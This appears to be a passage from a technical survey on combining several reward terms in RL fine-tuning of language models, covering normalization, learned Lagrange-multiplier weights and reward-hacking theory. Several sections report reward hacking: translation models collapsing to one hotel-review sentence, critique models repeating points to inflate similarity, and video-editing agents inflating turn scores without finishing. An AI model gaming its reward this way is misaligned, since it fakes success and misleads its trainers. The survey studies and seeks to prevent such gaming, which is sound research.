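Separate normalization weakens such a check when failures are rare. In the example, the broken output's normalized format score is −2.65, which becomes −0.53 after weighting. If its similarity is one standard deviation above average, the similarity term adds 0.60, which outweighs the format penalty, so training reinforces the broken output. Under ordinary GRPO, its reward would be well below the group's average. The tool-calling models' formatting improved overall under GDPO, but their correctness score had a much wider range than their format score.

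### Where equal influence goes wrong

Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that reward terms should not have equal influence when they differ in importance, as safety and style might, or when one scorer is less reliable than another. GDPO's weights can account for these differences, but someone still has to choose them.

Equal influence can also leave a policy with little to learn. In another experiment, Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that favors long answers with a term that favors the reference's length. MO-GRPO left both scores almost unchanged. On Llama, the reward model's score went from 5.26 to 5.28 and the length score stayed at 0.42, while GRPO raised the reward model's score to 5.56 and lowered the length score to 0.37. The researchers consider staying close to the starting model the best outcome when two goals conflict. This does avoid gaming, but the policy gained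 almost nothing from training by these two measures.

Noise is a problem when a term barely varies. If a language classifier gives every output in a group a score between 0.980 and 0.984, the differences probably mean nothing, yet separate normalization stretches them to the same spread as the differences in similarity. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for a single reward under GRPO. For a given amount of noise, the smallest possible error in the estimated update is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward, so halving the reward's standard deviation quadruples this minimum error. The proof does not cover rewards with several terms, but separate normalization likewise divides each term by its standard deviation.

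Implementations add a small constant ε to the standard deviation. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), which uses GDPO, relies on this constant to stabilize a format term that every output passes. The constant works well when the scores are identical, but its size matters when they are only nearly identical. With ε = 0.0001, normalization still scales a standard deviation of 0.001 up to 91% of the full spread, while ε = 0.05 would keep it at 2%. A designer could set ε close to the scorer's measurement error.

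Separate normalization can also invalidate a break-even calculation. One example is a group of three identical unpadded outputs and one padded output, scored with the weights of 0.6 and 0.2 that kept padding from raising the reward.

| | Honest outputs | Padded output |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Length score | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Weighted sum | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Advantage under GRPO | +0.58 | −1.73 |
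| Advantage with separate normalization | −0.23 | +0.69 |

After normalization, the padded output is 1.73 standard deviations above average on similarity and 1.73 below average on length. Its loss on length was four times its gain on similarity, but normalization makes the two equal, so the larger weight decides the result. Real groups vary more than this one, and none of the experiments with separate normalization tested for such a reversal. But whenever a term's scores spread widely, separate normalization shrinks all the differences between them, including the penalty for a large violation.

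Separate normalization also does not resolve a real conflict between reward terms. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) describes GDPO as still an implicit way of weighting rewards, in which updates for conflicting goals can interfere with each other.

Dividing each term by a fixed standard deviation avoids several of these problems. A nearly constant score stays nearly constant, and the break-even rule still works if the designer applies it to the scaled weights. But the measured deviation can become outdated. Ichihara and colleagues found that the statistics differ between kinds of text, which made training with fixed values unstable. The statistics also change as the policy learns, so weights that balance the terms at the start may not balance them later. Some designs adjust the weights during training for this reason.

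## Can the weights be learned during training?

A training program can learn the weights if the designer gives each term a target score. The program raises a term's weight while its score misses the target and lowers the weight once the score passes the target. In the study that introduced this method for composite rewards, learned weights beat fixed weights tuned over ten runs. That comparison covered only short dialogue replies, which were evaluated with a mix of other automatic metrics. Later work found that the learned weights can oscillate, and that quality can change while a score stays on target. None of the later experiments used a similarity score on long text.

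### From a target to a weight

Let θᵢ be the target for term i, and vᵢ the policy's average score on that term. The main objective, v₀, has no target. The program combines them in a *Lagrangian*:

```
L = v₀ + Σ μᵢ · (vᵢ − θᵢ)        with every μᵢ ≥ 0
```

Each weight μᵢ is a *Lagrange multiplier*. Updates to the policy increase L, and updates to the weights decrease it. Because L changes by vᵢ − θᵢ for each unit of μᵢ, the update for one weight is:

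```
new μᵢ = max(0, μᵢ + step · (θᵢ − vᵢ))
```

Suppose a METEOR term has a target of 0.23, a starting weight of 0.50 and a step of 4.

| Update | Average score | Target minus score | Change in weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | +0.05 | +0.20 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.22 | +0.01 | +0.04 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.26 | −0.03 | −0.12 | 0.62 |

After the third update the score is above its target, but the weight is still higher than at the start. If the score stayed at 0.26, the weight would take six more updates to reach zero, and the term would keep pushing the score up until then.

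To make the score match the target exactly, a designer can let the weight go below zero, so that the policy loses reward for scoring too high. For an upper limit, such as a maximum share of outputs with a broken format, the difference between the score and the target changes sign.

### Where a higher score stops helping

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to composite rewards. Researchers had already adjusted the KL coefficient β in a similar way, raising it when the policy moved too far from the starting model.

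The policy was GPT-2, a small early language model, which wrote the next utterance in conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. One reward term was the METEOR score of the generated utterance against the real one. The other was 1 if a classifier assigned both utterances the same intent, such as "question" or "inform", and 0 if not.

The researchers first trained on each term alone, with no KL penalty and five runs per term. As either score rose, measured quality improved and then declined. They call the score where quality starts to decline the term's *proxy point*.

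The METEOR and intent scores are correlated, so optimizing one also changes the other. To account for this, the researchers fitted a surface that predicts quality from both scores and took its highest point, at 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. These values differed from the proxy points of the separate terms and later worked better as targets. The peak's location is uncertain, though, because the surface is a tenth-degree polynomial fitted to runs that each maximized only one term, and the runs may not have reached that point.

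Measured quality was an average of six automatic metrics, with no human judgment. Three metrics measured word overlap with the reference (two versions of BLEU, and ROUGE-2), and three measured diversity (unique three-word sequences, vocabulary size and the length of the longest output). Moskovitz and colleagues write that they looked for a measure that would decline when either reward term rose too far, and did not try to model human preferences. The rise and fall in measured quality therefore results partly from how they chose the measure.

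The measure also rescales each metric to the range seen in the single-term runs. BLEU stayed below 0.004 for every method the paper compares, so very small differences in overlap could noticeably change the quality score.

### Fixed weights against learned ones

The researchers trained with PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO that estimates advantages with a separate network. They compared five designs.

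| Method | Main objective | Use of the targets |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | fixed weighted sum of the two terms | none |
| PPO-SAT | hitting both targets | fixed penalty on the squared distance from each |
| All-PPO | fixed weighted sum of the two terms | upper limits |
| μ-PPO | staying close to the starting model | lower limits |
| ξ-PPO | staying close to the starting model | exact values |

In the last two designs, training minimizes the KL divergence from the starting model while requiring the reward terms to meet their targets. The policy should move away from the starting model only as far as needed to meet those targets.

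To keep the weights from growing without limit, ξ-PPO passes each multiplier ξᵢ through a function that keeps it between −1 and 1:

```
weight on term i    = tanh(ξᵢ)
weight on closeness = 2 − tanh(ξ₁) − tanh(ξ₂)
```

If METEOR is above its target and has a weight of −0.5, while intent is below its target and has a weight of 0.5, closeness gets a weight of 2. If both scores stay far below their targets, their weights approach 1 and the weight on closeness approaches 0.

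μ-PPO and ξ-PPO achieved the highest quality scores, and ξ-PPO was slightly ahead at the end. μ-PPO let the intent score climb past its proxy point, which may explain the difference. All-PPO kept both scores below their limits but did less well, and Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to unstable training.

Both sides of the comparison had the same amount of preparation. PPO and PPO-SAT each used the best fixed weights from ten preliminary runs, and the constrained methods used targets from the ten single-term runs. For PPO, the best weights were 0.5 for METEOR and 1.0 for intent.

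The best fixed weights also depend on how long training lasts, since a weighting that works well for 128,000 steps may push a term too far by 384,000. In runs three times as long with unchanged settings, ξ-PPO was more stable than PPO. This stability is probably its most practical advantage, because a designer often doesn't know in advance when to stop training.

The method depends on accurate targets. With both targets 10% lower (about 0.21 and 0.43), quality rose faster at first but leveled off at a lower value. With both 10% higher (about 0.25 and 0.53), training did little to keep the policy close to the starting model, the scores rose past their useful range, and the policy ended up worse.

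### Searching for the targets in a single run

The ten preliminary runs take a lot of compute, so Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for targets during training with Nelder–Mead, which needs only a measurement of quality at each point it tries. With two targets, the search keeps three candidate pairs. It trains the policy to reach each pair, measures quality there, and replaces the worst pair with its mirror image across the midpoint of the other two.

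For example, suppose the pairs (METEOR, intent) are (0.18, 0.44), (0.20, 0.46) and (0.16, 0.46), and the last is worst. The midpoint of the first two is (0.19, 0.45), so the search tries (0.22, 0.44) next. Depending on the result, it then moves further in that direction or pulls back.

The search started near the untrained model's scores because it otherwise generated pairs of scores that the policy couldn't reach, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. Each pair could use at most an eighth of the run. The search took 256,000 steps, compared with about 1.4 million for ten preliminary runs and a final one. It also produced strong quality scores.

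With two terms, the range of reachable pairs was small, and the paper acknowledges that the starting candidates may already have included a reasonable pair. A reward with similarity, length, format and repetition terms would require searching over four targets.

Every version of the method needs to measure quality repeatedly with something other than the reward. The researchers suggest pausing training to ask human raters. If each pair used its full eighth of the run, the search would test eight pairs, and rating 200 outputs for each would take 1,600 ratings. That is affordable for many projects, but noisy ratings could make the search discard the wrong pair.

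### When the score stays on target and quality still changes

In 2025, Dai and colleagues reimplemented ξ-PPO as a baseline for their own method, using a seven-billion-parameter policy and replacing the two simple terms with one trained reward model. To find the target, they trained several times without a KL penalty, noted where the stronger gold model's ratings began to fall in each run, and chose the most conservative of those points.

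The learned weight kept the reward near its target, but the gold model's ratings kept changing. Response length also varied unpredictably, and learning the weight was the least stable of the methods compared.

A target fixes only the average score, so very different policies can meet it. A policy could reach an average METEOR score of 0.23 with plain replies, padded ones, or a mixture of excellent and terrible ones. ξ-PPO should favor the option closest to the starting model, but, as with any KL penalty, this does little to prevent padding.

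The experiment had only one reward term, so it did not test whether learned weights can balance several terms. Dai and colleagues also changed how the method limits the multiplier, because the original version adjusted too slowly for their short runs. That change may have caused some of the instability.

### Why the weights swing

In a sample run by Moskovitz and colleagues, the multipliers and the scores swung widely throughout training. The available theory for this kind of training guarantees at best that the average over all steps converges, which is little help to a designer who deploys the final model.

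Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, explain the swings with a simple system in which the policy and the weight each react to the other's last position:

```
new x = x + α · y
new y = y − α · x
```

The balance point is x = 0, y = 0. Starting at (1, 0) with α = 0.5, the system moves to (1, −0.5) and then to (0.75, −1). Its distance from the balance point grows from 1 to 1.12 to 1.25, so it spirals outward.

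To fix this, they predict the next shortfall as twice the current one minus the previous one. The table compares the two rules on the three METEOR scores from the earlier example. In real training, the different weights would also change the scores.

| Update | Shortfall | Ordinary new weight | Anticipated shortfall | New weight with anticipation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.05 | 0.70 | +0.05 | 0.70 |
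| 2 | +0.01 | 0.74 | −0.03 | 0.58 |
| 3 | −0.03 | 0.62 | −0.07 | 0.30 |

The weight now starts to fall at the second update, before the score passes its target, because the shortfall is shrinking quickly. The researchers prove that with this correction the final policy converges to the best one if training can choose any distribution over outputs. They also prove, under further assumptions, that the final policy gets close to the best one when it is a neural network.

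The method was tested on a seven-billion-parameter model, with a reward for helpfulness and a minimum level of safety. It met the safety condition and scored higher than ordinary updates on both helpfulness and safety. However, the steps were deliberately set large enough to make ordinary updates unstable, and the same two scorers supplied the rewards and evaluated the models.

### Multipliers in GRPO

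GRPO's normalization can prevent a rising multiplier on violations from strengthening the penalty much. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 0.05, and one output in eight breaks a format rule, which gives the violation score a standard deviation of 0.33. If the two are uncorrelated and both have a weight of 1, the correlation with the advantage is 0.15 for quality and 0.989 in magnitude for the violation score. Doubling the multiplier on violations changes these to 0.08 and 0.997. The rule already dominated the update, so the larger multiplier mostly reduces the influence of quality.

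*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) normalizes each term separately before applying the multipliers. Its targets are rates, such as a violation in at most 1% of runs. A designer can choose such a rate for a format check without looking for a proxy point. In a grid game, a driving simulator and a mathematics task, the method kept to its limits better than summing the rewards before normalizing, while task performance stayed level or improved.

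A learned multiplier could also fix a weakness of separate normalization. In the earlier example of a rare format failure, a fixed format weight of 0.2 was too small to stop training from reinforcing the broken output. A weight of 0.23 would have been enough, and a learned multiplier would keep rising toward it while failures exceeded their target rate.

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* instead omits the division by the standard deviation, because dividing changes the objective that the multipliers are part of. It keeps a separate multiplier for each spending budget and raises that multiplier when too many runs at that budget overspend.

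*AP-GRPO* (2026), on reconstructing impaired speech, rewards phonetic compatibility and uses an adaptive multiplier to enforce a minimum coverage score. Its reward adds the logarithm of coverage to the phonetic score. If the two scores were multiplied instead, an output with poor phonetic compatibility would gain little from better coverage. With a phonetic score of 0.1, raising coverage from 0.2 to 0.3 would add 0.01 to the product, but it adds 0.41 to the logarithm.

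### Finding the weight from fixed data

Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, calculate the multiplier from existing human comparisons, without generating new text. The best policy under a KL penalty has an exact formula for any given multiplier, so only the multiplier has to be found. One version of the method raises the required minimum by a bound on the learned score's error, so that the true average still meets the original minimum if the bound holds.

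The guarantee covers the average over prompts, not each output, and it assumes the program can compute that average exactly. The main experiment avoids this difficulty by having the policy choose between only two existing answers for each prompt. The minimum for helpfulness was −0.647 on the learned scale. The policy raised helpfulness from −0.887 to −0.648 on the training data and reached −0.629 on the test data, while its safety score also improved. The experiment did not train a language model to write new answers, so it could not show whether a policy would find new ways to game either score.

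Latham and Moharrami also point out a problem with setting targets for trained reward models. Comparisons between answers determine only differences in reward, so adding 5 to every answer's score would fit the human choices equally well but change whether the policy meets its target. METEOR and BLEU avoid this problem because their formulas fix the scale.

### Adjusting weights without score targets

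Other methods change the weights during training but do not aim for particular scores. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) adjusts each reward's influence according to how close that reward is to saturation. *SAW* (2026) recalculates the weights for each batch from each term's coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its mean).

The broadest comparison is Lu and Jiang's *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026). They trained models to be accurate, concise and clear on mathematics problems, using nine existing ways of combining the rewards, including fixed weights and Lagrange multipliers. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, eight of the nine improved conciseness and clarity at the expense of accuracy, and the ninth failed to learn. On a Qwen3 model of similar size, only fixed weights caused this trade-off, and the ninth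 method failed again. Learning the weights can therefore help, but on some models the easier terms, conciseness and clarity, still improve at the expense of accuracy.

Lu and Jiang show that, for small updates, a term improves if its covariance with the total reward is positive and declines if the covariance is negative. If similarity and length scores have standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.30 and a correlation of −0.5, similarity improves only when its weight is more than three times the length weight. Weights of 0.7 for similarity and 0.15 for length meet this condition, but raising the length weight to 0.25 would make similarity decline.

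The paper's own method, COVER, tracks the covariance between each term and the advantage and raises the term's weight when that covariance gets too low. It can therefore adjust the weight before the score has fallen far. On the mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 0.101 from its peak and ended at 0.435 with COVER, compared with a fall of 0.149 and a final accuracy of 0.358 with fixed weights.

### Similarity scores on long text

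Of the experiments with learned weights, only the one by Moskovitz and colleagues included a similarity score, and its outputs were single turns in a conversation. *SAW* tested its method on summaries of Reddit posts but scored them with a rubric, not by comparison with a reference. Li, Xu and colleagues added a ROUGE term to their reward for summarizing several documents, but they gave it the same weight as the topic term and did not adjust the weights toward targets during training.

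Long text would make it harder to choose a target, because a good answer's similarity score depends heavily on the prompt. Suppose good answers typically score 0.15 on a request for a story and 0.35 on a request for a factual explanation. A policy could meet an average target of 0.25 by writing good answers to both, or by writing a poor story that scores 0.10 and padding the explanation until it scores 0.40. Separate targets for stories and explanations would rule out this particular trade, but the designer would need more independent ratings to find a proxy point for each.

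## Do combined rewards stop the gaming or move it to the weakest term?

Combined rewards have stopped the gaming in some cases and moved it in others. Adding a second similarity score stopped a translation model from translating hundreds of different sentences as the same hotel review. But critique-writing models learned a new exploit after a fix, and video-editing agents learned to collect an added reward while their finished work got worse. A second term seems to help most when it gives a low score to the text that exploits the first. Theory suggests the damage may also fall on qualities no term measures.

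### What would count as evidence

The total reward can rise because the text improves or because the policy has found another exploit. To tell these apart, researchers need to run the same training with and without the added term and log every term separately. They also need a held-out measure of quality, one that is not part of the reward. The table shows how to interpret the possible results when the added term has made the original exploit rarer.

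| Other reward terms | Held-out quality | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Higher | The added term stopped the gaming |
| One rises sharply | Lower | The gaming moved to that term |
| Steady | Lower | The added term suppressed useful text or disrupted training |
| One rises sharply | Higher | The policy improved at something that term measures |

Few experiments have all three parts. The medical question-answering study, for example, took its hacking rate from the same detectors as its penalties.

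### Three meanings of "weakest"

The "weakest term" could mean the one least related to quality, the one whose score is easiest to raise without improving the text, or the one whose scores vary most within a group, and these can be three different terms.

| Term | Correlation with human ratings | Reward gained from the easiest exploit | Weighted standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.40 | 0.06, by padding | 0.03 |
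| Readability | 0.20 | 0.04, by using simpler words | 0.08 |
| Format | 0.05 | 0, because nearly every output passes | 0.01 |

Format is the weakest indicator of quality, but the policy has almost nothing to gain from gaming it because almost every output already earns the full format score. Similarity is the best indicator of quality and also offers the largest gain from gaming. Readability has the most influence on the updates. If the terms are independent, it accounts for 86% of the variance in the advantage, so the policy would probably simplify its vocabulary before it learned to pad its outputs.

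In this example, the spread of each term's scores affects which term the model games first, and the gain available from each term affects which one it ends up gaming. How closely that term tracks quality determines how much harm the gaming does. A large spread seems to have mattered when translation models drifted into English, which raised their readability scores, since rescaling the terms prevented the drift.

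### When a second term stopped the gaming

The clearest early success is in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* by Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023). They first trained small translation models in the ordinary way on 4.3 million English-German sentence pairs, then fine-tuned them with *minimum risk training*, a relative of reinforcement learning. For each source sentence, the model generates 12 translations, a metric scores them, and the update shifts probability toward the higher-scoring ones. They repeated this with different metrics and tracked the scores on the metrics they were not optimizing.

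When BLEURT was the only objective, the English-to-German model collapsed. Its BLEURT score rose by 15%, but its BLEU score fell to zero, and its scores on BERTScore and COMET, another trained scorer, fell below zero. The model translated 689 of the 3,003 test sentences as the same garbled German sentence about a hotel's good location and helpful staff, and another 386 as a version that differed by one capital letter. BLEURT gave the hotel sentence 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.90 against "a".

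Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the translation training data, which would make such sentences easy for the model to produce. They suspect that BLEURT doesn't penalize them because its own training data comes from similar collections. BARTScore also failed, leading the German-to-English model to write "Mallorca!" over and over. With a recall version of BARTScore, the model could add certain suffixes to a correct translation without lowering its score.

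The researchers then combined BLEURT with a second metric. Adding BERTScore removed the collapse, and so did adding COMET. They measured this with the entropy of the output sentences, which is low when the model keeps repeating itself:

| Source of the translations | Entropy |
|---|---|
| Human references | 11.55 |
| Model trained on BLEURT | 6.58 |
| Model trained on BLEURT and BERTScore | 11.55 |
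| Model trained on BLEURT and COMET | 11.55 |

A model that chose equally among about 96 sentences would have an entropy of 6.58 bits. An entropy of 11.55 bits is the maximum for 3,003 sentences and means that practically every output is different. Bad translations would also reach this maximum if they were all different, so the entropy shows only that this particular exploit disappeared.

Scores on metrics outside the reward are better evidence. When the reward combined BLEURT and BERTScore, scores on COMET and UniTE, a similar trained scorer, improved substantially. When it combined BLEURT and COMET, the UniTE score rose by about 14.5% and the model kept its scores on BLEU and BERTScore. There was no human evaluation.

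The break-even rule explains why BERTScore worked. Suppose an honest translation scores 0.70 on BLEURT and 0.60 on BERTScore. By the percentages in the study, switching to the hotel sentence would raise BLEURT by about 0.10 and lower BERTScore by about 0.65. The exploit would then increase the combined reward only if BERTScore had less than about a sixth of BLEURT's weight, so the weight didn't have to be chosen carefully to stop it.

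Adding supervised fine-tuning on the references also worked, with the best results when it made up 40% or 60% of the objective. It anchors the policy to good translations instead of to the starting model, so it could discourage an exploit that the starting model already uses.

Experiments on other tasks have had similar success. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025), which studies models that read text and images, reports that answers kept getting shorter and often became incomplete while the accuracy reward rose. A length penalty applied only to incorrect answers kept the length stable without penalizing short correct ones.

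*What Broke & Why* reports a run that removed every auxiliary term from the reward of its tool-using model, leaving only F1. The policy spammed its tools and training collapsed, so the run ended at around step 600. With a plain sum of all the terms, training did not collapse but declined over time. The runs that remove the auxiliary terms one by one are incomplete, so it is unclear which of them prevented the collapse.

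*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) tested its two reward terms separately. The model had to build structured outputs from known parts. One term rewarded the right parts, the other rewarded the right structure, and together they led to more exact matches than either did alone. Both terms measure something a correct answer needs, so they are harder to game than a term such as answer length.

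### Flaws that scores share

Adding a second metric doesn't prevent an exploit that both metrics overrate. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their method, which detects flaws by looking for disagreement between metrics. If every metric had the same flaw, all the scores would rise together and training would appear to be going well.

Metrics built on the same pretrained model are especially likely to agree. BERTScore and BLEURT both use BERT, and their scores correlated at 0.82 on translations out of English, despite the BLEURT collapse. COMET and UniTE both use XLM-RoBERTa and were also closely correlated, so the rise in UniTE scores after training on COMET is weak evidence of better translations. BLEU is a more independent check because it only counts matching words.

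A second score can still be useful even if it correlates highly with the first on ordinary text. BERTScore and BLEURT usually agree, but BERTScore gave the hotel sentence a very low score. The second score needs to disagree with the first on the exploit, and a designer can't tell whether it will from a correlation measured before training.

*Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks* (Huang and Baldwin, 2023) found that BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET can all penalize small changes to a translation more than human raters do. Huang and Baldwin searched for small changes to German-to-English translations that made a metric's score drop sharply. In one example, the translation has "a large casserole" where the reference has "a large pot". COMET's score fell by 2.44 standard deviations, while human ratings fell by 0.95.

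Huang and Baldwin compared the drops in metric scores and human ratings across 36 combinations of metric, test year and method of changing the text. In 25 of them, the metric penalized the changes significantly more than people did. This is a different flaw from overrating a bad sentence, and the researchers did not train a policy on the scores. But if all three metrics penalize unusual words too harshly, combining them would not correct the bias, and a policy trained on the combination might learn to always choose the safest wording.

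### When the gaming moved

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* describes two exploits and the changes that followed them. Its models read two answers to a question, write critiques, and choose the better answer. A model that guesses will be right half the time, so a correct verdict is weak evidence that the critiques are sound. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed critiques in 26% of the cases where its verdict was correct.

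*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* therefore adds a similarity term. Another language model extracts the main points from the generated critique and from a human one, then compares them. The reward is:

```
−1               if the format is invalid
 0               if the verdict is wrong
 1 + λ · match   if the verdict is right

match = 1 if the F1 between the two sets of points is above 0.5, otherwise 0
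```

When the researchers measured similarity by recall, the policy wrote far too many critiques, so they switched to F1. In longer runs, the policy began to repeat identical critiques. Its outputs became extremely long, the similarity reward rose, and the reward for correct verdicts fell. The researchers then instructed the comparing model to check for repeated arguments before scoring.

Repetition can raise F1 if the comparing model counts every copy. Suppose a human made two points, and the policy makes four, one of which matches. Precision is 0.25, recall is 0.50 and F1 is 0.33, so the match reward is zero. If the policy repeats the matching point three more times, four of its seven points match. Precision rises to 0.57 and F1 to 0.53, so the policy gets the full match reward without adding new content.

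The gate on correct verdicts could not fully prevent this. It blocks credit for each wrong verdict, but a large enough gain in similarity can still make up for more wrong verdicts. With λ set to 1, a policy that is right 80% of the time and earns the match reward in 30% of those cases averages 1.04, while one that is right 70% of the time and earns it in 90% of those cases averages 1.33.

In this sequence, the gaming stayed within the similarity term but exploited a different flaw in how that term counted. It did not move to format or to the verdict. The similarity term was still useful overall. On seven test sets, a seven-billion-parameter model averaged 0.616 without it and 0.634 with it. The paper reports the second average as 0.648, which doesn't match its own scores. Removing the gate lowered the average from 0.634 to 0.628. The paper does not compare training with and without the repetition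 check, so the benefit of that last fix is unknown.

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) gives a cleaner example of an added term becoming the target. It trained agents to edit videos over many turns. One run rewarded only the finished result, and another added a judge's score for each turn, with a fixed weight. In the second run, the turn score kept rising after update 30 while the result score fell. The agents failed to finish within their limits in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3% when only the result counted. Scores fell on all but one type of task.

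Here the added term was easy to raise, because an agent could take turns that looked sensible without ever delivering a video. But it helped early in training. When the researchers reduced its weight to zero between updates 20 and 30, the agents averaged 0.568 on three types of task, about level with the 0.559 from rewarding results alone. On the fourth type, they improved on the untrained model by 0.141, compared with 0.050 from rewarding results alone. Removing a term before the policy learns to exploit it may therefore work better than balancing it against the others, though a designer would have to find the right moment.

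Repeated fixes may also teach the policy to disguise an exploit. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) simulates rule systems, such as drug patents and credit cards, in which a model looks for loopholes and new rules close them. When the researchers extended this from 10 rounds to 100 in five settings, loopholes kept accumulating. Later outputs often contained the same exploit, reworded to comply with the new rule. Many of the rules had targeted the exploit's visible form rather than its mechanism. These settings differ greatly from a similarity reward, but a stock-phrase detector also targets wording and so has the same weakness.

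### When extra terms lower quality without clear gaming

Adding a reward term can lower quality by discouraging useful behavior, even if the policy hasn't found a new exploit. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), training on a rubric-based reward raised a model's benchmark score from 22.8 to 24.6 but made its outputs much longer. The researchers suspected reward hacking, so they added a penalty that starts at 8,000 tokens of reasoning and reduces the reward to zero at 16,000. The reasoning shrank to about 4,000 tokens, but the score fell to 20.9, lower than before reinforcement learning, so at least some of the extra length had been useful.

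*Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, Pradipta's 2025 bachelor's thesis at the University of Groningen, reports a much larger fall. It compares three rewards for training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, with five runs per reward. All three rewards give zero to outputs in the wrong format.

| | Minimal | With length and repetition | With reasoning markers too |
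|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Weight on format | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Weight on length | – | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Weight on avoiding repetition | – | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Weight on words such as "First" and "Next" | – | – | 0.10 |
| Test accuracy | 48.4% | 22.8% | 29.9% |
| Average output, in tokens | 287 | 412 | 385 |

Three of the five runs with length and repetition terms collapsed. Pradipta gives two explanations. One is reward hacking, where the policy learns to write long, empty text to earn the length bonus. The other is conflicting gradients, where the terms push the model's parameters in incompatible directions and make training unstable.

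The formulas help to separate these explanations. The length score rises with output length up to 500 tokens, from 0.8 to 1.8 for correct answers and from −0.9 to −0.1 for wrong ones. Because the score has a weight of 0.10, this increase adds at most 0.10 to the reward, while a correct answer adds at least 0.80. Accuracy was about 26 percentage points lower with the second, more elaborate reward than with the minimal one, which lowers the average reward by at least 0.20. Writing longer text and losing that much accuracy would therefore reduce the total even under the second reward.

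Based on the reported accuracies and average lengths, the model from the minimal runs would earn roughly 0.43 from the accuracy and length terms of the second reward, while the models trained on that reward earned about 0.21. Format and repetition add at most 0.10 together, which is too little to make up the difference. This looks more like failed training than gaming, because the policy ended with less total reward than it could have earned by solving problems, though the longer outputs may have exploited the length term.

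GRPO could produce this result without any conflict in the average reward. If the model solves 20% of problems and is equally likely to solve each one, about a quarter of its groups of six outputs contain no correct answer. In those groups only the length and repetition rewards differ, so normalization produces a full-size update toward longer wrong answers. The thesis does not report the separate gradients or advantages that would confirm this.

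These results don't establish that fewer terms are generally better. The second reward adds two terms at once and also cuts the weight on format, so the effect of each change is unknown. Accuracy rose when a fifth term was added. The results for that reward are also inconsistent. Nearly all its outputs contained step markers, and outputs with markers were correct about half the time, which would imply an overall accuracy near 50% instead of 29.9%. The experiment used one small model and one dataset, and six outputs per prompt leave little room for exploration.

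### What theory predicts

Two theoretical results are relevant to whether adding reward terms could ever be enough to stop the gaming. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several attributes of the world and an agent whose reward includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so increasing one eventually requires reducing another.

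In one of their examples, four attributes are equally valuable and their squares can add up to at most 100. The table applies this limit to a reward that counts only two of the four.

| Each rewarded attribute | Each omitted attribute | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True value rises with the reward at first and then falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization settles on a final state, it drives every attribute the reward omits to its minimum. A stronger theorem covers cases in which no feasible state stays good when any attribute becomes extreme. In those cases, if an omitted attribute can fall low enough, optimizing any reward that omits it eventually pushes true value below any chosen level.

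In this model, adding a term protects one more attribute, but the theorem still applies as long as the reward omits something valuable. The loss then falls on the omitted attributes, not on the weakest of the included terms. In a story, for example, similarity, length and format could all improve while the plot stops making sense. A log of the separate terms would show only the improvements, so the held-out measure is important for detecting the loss.

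The theorem fits a short training run poorly because it assumes that the agent pushes its reward all the way to the maximum and faces a real trade-off between qualities. An undertrained model may be able to improve several qualities at once, which could be one reason why similarity rewards helped base models more than models that already followed instructions.

Another of their theorems is more encouraging for short runs. If the reward covers the attributes that currently give the most value for the resources they use, every increase in reward within some region around the starting point also increases true value. The theorem assumes that the agent doesn't waste resources, and the proof doesn't say how large the region is. Updating the reward whenever other attributes become more important can extend the improvement. This supports correcting rewards during training, as the critique researchers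 did, if someone notices the damage in time.

A KL penalty limits how far the policy's probabilities for texts move from the starting model's, whereas the theorem requires small changes in the attributes. If the starting model already pads often, the policy can pad many more outputs with only a small increase in KL divergence, though readers would notice the difference.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a reward is impossible to hack. They call a reward and the true objective *hackable* if some policy earns more reward than another but does worse on the true objective. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) applies this definition to language models by averaging the reward and the true objective over prompts.

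Their example is a robot that can clean three equally valuable rooms but earns a reward only for the attic and the bedroom. If the robot makes a fixed choice for each room, more reward never means less true value. If it chooses at random, the reward becomes hackable:

| Policy | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean attic and bedroom with probability 0.6 each, never the kitchen | 1.2 | 1.2 |
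| Clean attic and bedroom with probability 0.5 each, always the kitchen | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Language models also sample their outputs at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies leaves room to vary every probability slightly in every direction, the only unhackable rewards are constant ones, which give no training signal, and ones that rank all the policies exactly as the true objective does. (A true objective that rates every policy equally is a trivial exception.) No practical combination of similarity, length and format terms would rank every policy correctly.

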